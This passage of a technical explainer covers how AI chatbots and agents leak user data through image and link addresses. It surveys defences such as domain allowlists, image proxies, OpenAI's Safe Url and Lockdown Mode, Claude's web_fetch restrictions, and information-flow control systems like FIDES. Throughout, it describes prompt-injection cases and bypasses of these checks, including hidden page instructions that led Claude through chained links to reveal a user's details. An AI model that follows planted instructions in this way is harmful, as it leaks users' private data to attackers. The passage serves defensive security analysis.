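A list of domains controls which server the browser contacts, but whether data leaks depends on who can read what that server receives. Willison describes two more leaks of this kind, in which the lists applied to requests that agents made themselves:

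| Product | Permitted destination | How an outsider could get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | Google's domains | By publishing a small program there |
| Writer.com | All CloudFront addresses | By becoming a CloudFront customer |
| Agentforce | A domain with an expired registration | By buying the domain |
| Superhuman | The domain of Google Docs | By creating a form there |
| Antigravity's browser tool | A site for inspecting web requests | By creating a page there to record requests |
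| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent | Anthropic's own API | By having the agent upload files to the attacker's account |

A permitted server can also forward a request to another site, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. If a server redirects the browser, the browser checks the new address against the policy, but it can't check a request that the server makes itself.

A permitted domain is therefore safe only if outsiders can't use it to collect data or forward requests to other servers, and if its owner keeps the registration. These conditions must hold for as long as the domain is on the list. Large domains rarely meet them because they host many services, and the team that runs a chatbot may not know them all. Willison, writing about a similar list for one of Anthropic's tools, called finding domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition". The conditions are easier to meet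 with a server that the chatbot's own company owns and uses only to deliver images.

PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers not to permit whole groups of addresses on any site that hosts material from the public. It also recommends blocking images from a permitted domain unless the agent needs to show them. Salesforce now removes web addresses from the answers of one of its newer agents by default, and administrators add exceptions. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the Google Docs domain from the Superhuman case as its example. The domain is a reasonable choice because employees want links to their own documents. But if the administrator also allows images from it, an outsider's form could receive data without a click.

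### Fetching images through the company's own server

An *image proxy* is a server that fetches pictures for the user. The interface replaces each outside image address with one on the company's own server, which requests the picture and passes it to the browser. Users can then see images from any site, and the policy only has to permit the proxy. The outside server doesn't learn the user's IP address or browser type, so a proxy would have hidden some of the details that Permiso's tracking image collected.

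A basic proxy doesn't protect the conversation. If the model has put a salary in an image address, the proxy requests that address and delivers the salary to the attacker, just as the browser would have done. The proxy may also weaken a strict policy, because the browser requests only a trusted server's address. The company does get a record of each request and can block suspicious ones in one place.

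GitHub's proxy, Camo, fetches an image only if its address has a valid cryptographic signature, according to Legit Security. When someone saves a document with outside images, GitHub replaces their addresses with signed ones. A model can't produce a valid signature, so it can't invent an address containing private data and have Camo request it. The 2025 leak from Copilot Chat nevertheless used properly signed images, and GitHub stopped it by turning off images in the chat.

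The safeguard works better for ordinary documents than for chats. The author of a project page usually chooses its images before anyone reads it, so the choice can't reveal anything about the reader. A model chooses images after it has read the user's private data, so its choice can carry information about that data even if every address is fixed in advance.

### Official guidance

The OWASP GenAI Security Project advises encoding a model's output, which mainly defends against scripts. Singh and colleagues add that the right precaution depends on which program receives the text, and they also recommend filtering out personal information. These measures do not reliably stop an image from leaking data, because the image is valid HTML and a filter may not recognise a salary or a sentence from an email as private.

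Microsoft's advice is closer to the problem. In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) described three kinds of defence:

- prevention, including stricter system prompts and a technique that sets untrusted text apart from the rest;
- detection, with software that looks for planted instructions;
- limits on the damage, including controls on access to data, requests for the user's consent, and "deterministic blocking" of known ways to send data out.

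Deterministic blocking uses ordinary software to enforce a fixed rule, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgement. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft blocks methods including images inserted as HTML and malicious links. This is the right kind of defence for image leaks, but it covers only known methods. SearchLeak bypassed it a year later by combining an image with a different permitted service.

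The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection, which is a strong argument for limiting what a successful attack can do. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) cite and build on this warning. They compare modern attacks to malware that works in seven stages, from getting instructions into the context window to achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. They argue that treating prompt injection as a version of SQL injection leads people to expect a sufficiently accurate classifier to solve it, and they want defences at every stage instead.

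Restrictions on rendering act at the last stage, so they can help even when every earlier defence has failed. But adding layers is less effective than it seems, because attackers can study each defence and design a single attack that passes all of them, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. Four defences that each stop 90% of attacks can therefore let through more than the one in 10,000 expected if they worked independently.

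### Why the flaw keeps coming back

None of these defences is new, and Microsoft was using a Content Security Policy against image leaks by June 2023. But companies have to apply them separately in every app, viewer and feature that displays a model's text. Embrace The Red notes, for example, that OpenAI's check on image addresses was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may not know the check exists. In his own security work, he often found that not everybody used a good defence when there was one.

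Google is an example of how this happens in a large company. Within a year, Rehberger reported image leaks in Vertex AI, Bard, NotebookLM and AI Studio. He also found one in Colab, Google's online programming notebook. To address the related problem with links, the Colab team added a confirmation page that appeared before a link opened. Embrace The Red reported that the page didn't appear for links to Google's own domains, where outsiders can publish programs. Trusting Google's domains had also undermined Bard's policy.

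New features can also make an old weakness more dangerous. Embrace The Red rated the Vertex AI leak as medium because the product couldn't yet bring in outside material by itself, so an attack depended on the user pasting in hostile text. Once Bard could read documents and emails, attackers no longer needed the user to do that, and they had more to steal. A company that reviews its renderer only when the renderer changes would miss this kind of risk.

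One company's fix also does not protect another's users. In April 2026, three months after the Superhuman case became public, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's agent Codex could leak emails through Google Forms in the same way. OpenAI had recently extended Codex from programming to everyday office work, with more than 90 new plugins and features. A user only had to ask for help with their inbox to trigger the leak. OpenAI fixed it, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*.

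A company could build one component that displays model output safely and require every product to use it. The component would block outside requests by default, so if a team forgot about the risk, its product would fail to show some images rather than leak data. This is harder when a company licenses code or buys products from elsewhere. Antigravity inherited an image leak from code that Google had licensed. PromptArmor examined Superhuman because the writing-software company Grammarly had recently bought it, and found unsafe images in Grammarly's own documents and in a new agent called Superhuman Go. That agent could load an image directly from an attacker's domain, without going through Google Forms.

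## Checking the exact address and asking the user

A list of trusted domains limits where data can go, but a model can still put any data into an address on a permitted domain. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore begun to check the whole address. If an address already existed on the public web, or the user supplied it, the model can't have added private data to it, such as the user's salary.

### From trusted sites to known addresses

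OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of well-known sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. The web is also so large that a strict list would produce constant false alarms. In January 2026, Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell described the company's alternative, which works like this:

1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
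2. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, for example to read an article or display an image, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the index contains the address, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If not, the software either tells the model to try another site or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

The crawler has no access to the user's salary, so the addresses it has recorded are unlikely to contain it. The match has to be exact for this to work. If the index contains `https://charts.example/sales.png` and the model adds a query string containing the salary, the new address fails the check even though the domain is the same. The check would also have caught the Superhuman leak through Google Forms.

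The same strictness can block the sales chart or trigger a warning. The crawler would have recorded the address ending in `?year=2025&region=north` only if it had found that particular chart on a public page. Every service that builds a picture from values in the address has this problem, and so do pages too new for the crawler to have found. As Embrace The Red understands it, ChatGPT makes an exception for links that users type themselves and treats them as safe for the rest of the chat.

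OpenAI guarantees only that the address itself won't quietly leak a user's data. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the page. A tracking image can also pass the check if its address is public and never changes.

### How url_safe became stricter

The check began as `url_safe`, OpenAI's December 2023 fix for the image leak in ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't explain how its server checked an address. Johann Rehberger guessed that the server might use Bing's search index.

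He also kept finding ways around `url_safe`, and reported several to OpenAI in October 2024. By then an attacker had more to gain. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that a hostile PDF could make ChatGPT leak a user's earlier chats as well as whatever they typed next. Tenable (2025) also got past `url_safe` and could reach any website, because the check approved every address on one domain.

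OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated. In January 2026 it published the design, along with a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The index turned out to be OpenAI's own, not Bing's. Rehberger considers the new design a significant improvement but not a complete solution, and he notes on his blog, Embrace The Red, that the paper acknowledges a remaining leak.

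By March 2026, OpenAI was calling the mechanism Safe Url. It also covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for writing long reports. In OpenAI's terms, a *source* is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page, and Safe Url guards the *sink*, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link.

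Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT as a product is harder to exploit than the model alone. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether instructions planted in material that models read could make them send out a secret. Through the API, the model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials, but none of the 48 valid trials on ChatGPT succeeded. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't attribute this to Safe Url or any other mechanism. Zero successes in 48 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

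### How much a choice of address can reveal

The benefit of fixed addresses can be calculated in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a model can fill a field of *L* characters, choosing each one from *S* symbols. With 200 characters and 64 symbols, the field can carry

`L × log2(S) = 200 × log2(64) = 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits`

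which is enough for a couple of sentences from an email. If the model can only choose one of *N* addresses that already exist, the most its choice can reveal is

`log2(N) = log2(1,024) = 10 bits`

for *N* = 1,024. The limit per request is 120 times lower. It also rises slowly as an attacker publishes more pages, since doubling their number adds only one bit. Even a million addresses give about 20 bits.

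Even ten bits can reveal private information. One bit is enough to show whether someone has a particular illness, and ten can place a salary in one of 1,024 bands. The limit applies to each request separately, so *k* requests can reveal up to *k* × log2(*N*) bits. At 10 bits each, two requests can carry a six-digit security code, which contains about 20 bits, and 120 requests have the same capacity as the free field. A company that fixes the addresses therefore also needs to limit how many requests a model can make.

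Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a repeated request never reaches the server, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either measure helps most when the attacker has few addresses in the index. With five requests and eight addresses, ruling out repeats lowers the limit from 15 bits to 12.7. With five requests and 1,024 addresses, the limit stays at almost exactly 50 bits, so capping the total number of requests would be more useful.

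These figures are upper limits. A real attacker would usually learn less, because models make mistakes and requests can arrive out of order.

### Claude's rule against composed addresses

Anthropic's `web_fetch` tool, which lets Claude read a web page, uses a simpler test. Under the rule that Willison (2025) quoted when the tool was released in September 2025, Claude can open only addresses that the user provided or that came from an earlier search or fetch. The software needs no index of the web, because it only checks whether the address has already appeared in the conversation. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add the user's answers to an attacker's address, the software blocks the request even if Claude follows the instruction.

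Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, warns that some risk remains. It suggests disabling the tool where Claude handles sensitive data, limiting the number of fetches (unlimited by default), or permitting only certain domains. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, but this limit alone would offer little protection, since 250 freely chosen characters can carry 1,500 bits.

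The check's weakness was that it permitted links from pages Claude had already fetched, including pages written by an attacker. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher named Ayush Paul used this weakness to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul built a site with planted instructions that led Claude through a series of links. Each link Claude chose revealed only a little, but Claude could follow many. The site showed the instructions only to Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong.

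Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic fixed the leak by stopping `web_fetch` from following links in the pages it fetches. As a result, Claude can no longer open a study that an article links to unless a search returns the study or the user pastes the link.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules give different results for some addresses:

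| Address | ChatGPT's check | Claude's `web_fetch` in chat since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An article that a search returned | Loads if the index contains it | Opens |
| A link the user pasted | Loads | Opens |
| A new link on a hostile page | Blocked or needs the user's approval | Refused |
| An address to which the model added a salary | Blocked or needs the user's approval | Refused |

Developers who use Claude through the API don't automatically get the stricter version. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer, Chinese edition of the documentation, still lists earlier fetches as a permitted source of addresses by default. Results from the developer's own tools are also permitted, even when a tool only repeats text that Claude wrote. Developers can exclude any of these sources with a setting called `url_sources`. The tool also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or key, unless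 the secret appears in the system prompt or in the text of a user's message. This check wouldn't catch private details such as a salary or a home city.

### What a warning asks of the user

When ChatGPT can't verify a link, it may show a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog contains a warning that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It also shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. In the March 2026 description of Safe Url, the user sees the information that would be sent.

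Showing the user the address is better than Antigravity's permission prompt, which hid the destination. A user who sees their own salary in an address has a good reason to stop. But the data may be in a form they can't read, and many legitimate addresses also contain long strings of meaningless characters. Copying the link is no safer than opening it if the user then pastes it into a browser, because the server receives the same address.

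Another difficulty is that frequent warnings can train people to click without thinking. Suppose an assistant shows ten warnings a week, and one warning a year concerns a real attack. A user who approves all 520 without reading them will save effort and be right 99.8% of the time, but will also approve the attack. OpenAI makes this argument against strict domain lists, which produce frequent warnings. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, likewise warn that asking users to confirm actions can lead to "confirmation fatigue".

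The argument is plausible, but neither OpenAI nor Costa and colleagues measured the effect. They don't show how many warnings are too many, or whether displaying the data makes people more careful. A company could find out by mixing harmless test links into ordinary use and counting how often people open the ones that contain their own details.

OpenAI's design reduces the number of warnings by loading known public addresses without one and by allowing the software to have the model look for another source instead of asking the user. Looking for another source suits research, where several pages may contain the same fact, but it doesn't work when the user needs one particular page, such as a private booking.

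A warning can also come earlier, when the user turns on a risky feature. OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for this in February 2026. In Codex, for example, the settings page for internet access has a label explaining what changes, what the risks are and when access is appropriate. Users see the label once instead of hundreds of times, but they have to decide whether to allow access before they know which addresses the agent will contact.

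### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced on the same day as these labels, takes most such decisions away from the user. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the main restrictions:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only saved copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
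| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas | No network access, even with the user's approval |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but can use files the user uploads |

Even when addresses are fixed, the choice of page can reveal a little information to the site's owner. Saved copies prevent this, because the owner receives no request when ChatGPT reads a page from OpenAI's store.

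OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Lockdown Mode is meant for a small group with strong security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it. At first, it was available only to organisations, including companies, schools and healthcare providers. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said it suits people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

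Willison (2026) welcomed it because it uses fixed rules to block the route by which data could leak, instead of relying on another AI system that an attacker might also fool to judge each request. He also said its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. That is a fair reading, because OpenAI's default check is meant to prevent leaks the user wouldn't notice, and it still lets a user approve an unverified address or a model choose among public addresses.

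Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model. A malicious file can still make an answer wrong, and ChatGPT keeps its memories, so the private data remains in the context window. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every leak, and Check Point's pop-up window escaped the restrictions. The mode doesn't change Codex's network access, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

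Connected apps are the largest exception. For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them to permit an action that changes something, even in a trusted app, only if they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. This is the right test, because an agent that can post a comment or fill in a form can send data out without using a web address. The test also requires administrators to know who can see the effects of every action in every app.

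### Tracking where data came from

Lockdown Mode removes features whether or not a request involves private data. A system that tracked where each piece of data came from could allow harmless requests and block dangerous ones. Telling the model to keep secrets is a fragile way to do this. In one set of tests in *The Framing Gap*, a rule against disclosing a secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. When the rule listed specific behaviours without that phrase, the rate was 48.8%.

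*Information-flow control* puts the rule in ordinary software instead. The software labels data, updates the labels as the data moves, and checks them before anything leaves. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which divides the work between two models. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't use tools. A program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security rules before every tool call. If a hostile email supplied a false address for a message, the program would not send confidential data there.

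According to the same survey, CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured a much larger drop in task completion for their system, FIDES, though the two results come from different experiments.

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who could read every part may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cara can read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dev can read another, a summary of both is for Bob and Cara only. Before a tool call, the software applies two rules:

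- It allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- It allows data to leave only if everyone who would receive it is on the list of permitted readers.

Under the second rule, an attacker's server could never receive a user's private email, even in an address that looked respectable.

Once the model reads a single web page, everything it writes afterwards has to be treated as untrusted, because nobody can tell which part of its context window influenced which word. A simple agent that follows these rules soon can't do much. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text under a name, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the text itself. A second model with no tools can read the text and, for example, summarise it.

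The main model sometimes needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can then limit the second model to answering yes or no. A planted instruction can still make the answer wrong, but it can pass only one bit to the main model. This limit is similar to the one on fixed addresses, except that it restricts what reaches the main model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

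| Setting | Simple agent without rules | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent. Hiding untrusted text without enforcing the rules still let 21 attacks succeed, because the main model could request that text. When the rules were enforced, no attack that broke the rules succeeded against any of the agents. FIDES regained about a fifth of the task completions that the simple agent lost under the rules, but its completion rate was still 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection.

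Some of that loss is unavoidable under these rules, even with a better model. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid because a prompt injection relies on the same behavior. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which confused the names of stored texts or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so the loss is probably smaller today.

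Tracking data also doesn't prevent every leak. FIDES controls the data in a tool call but not what an observer might infer from which calls the agent makes, or when. A rule strict enough to prevent this would forbid almost every outside call after the agent had read anything private. Costa and colleagues accept the smaller leak to keep the system usable, much as OpenAI does with its public addresses.

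A chat product would need to change two of FIDES's default settings. FIDES normally treats the user's messages as public, so a salary typed into the chat would be unprotected unless the developer labelled it private. It also treats the final answer as harmless and checks only tool calls, which is reasonable if the interface prints plain text. If the interface loads images, the software has to check the answer's labels before the renderer receives it. Costa and colleagues note that developers can move the check earlier when answers aren't harmless, but the software would then also need to know which addresses the interface will fetch.
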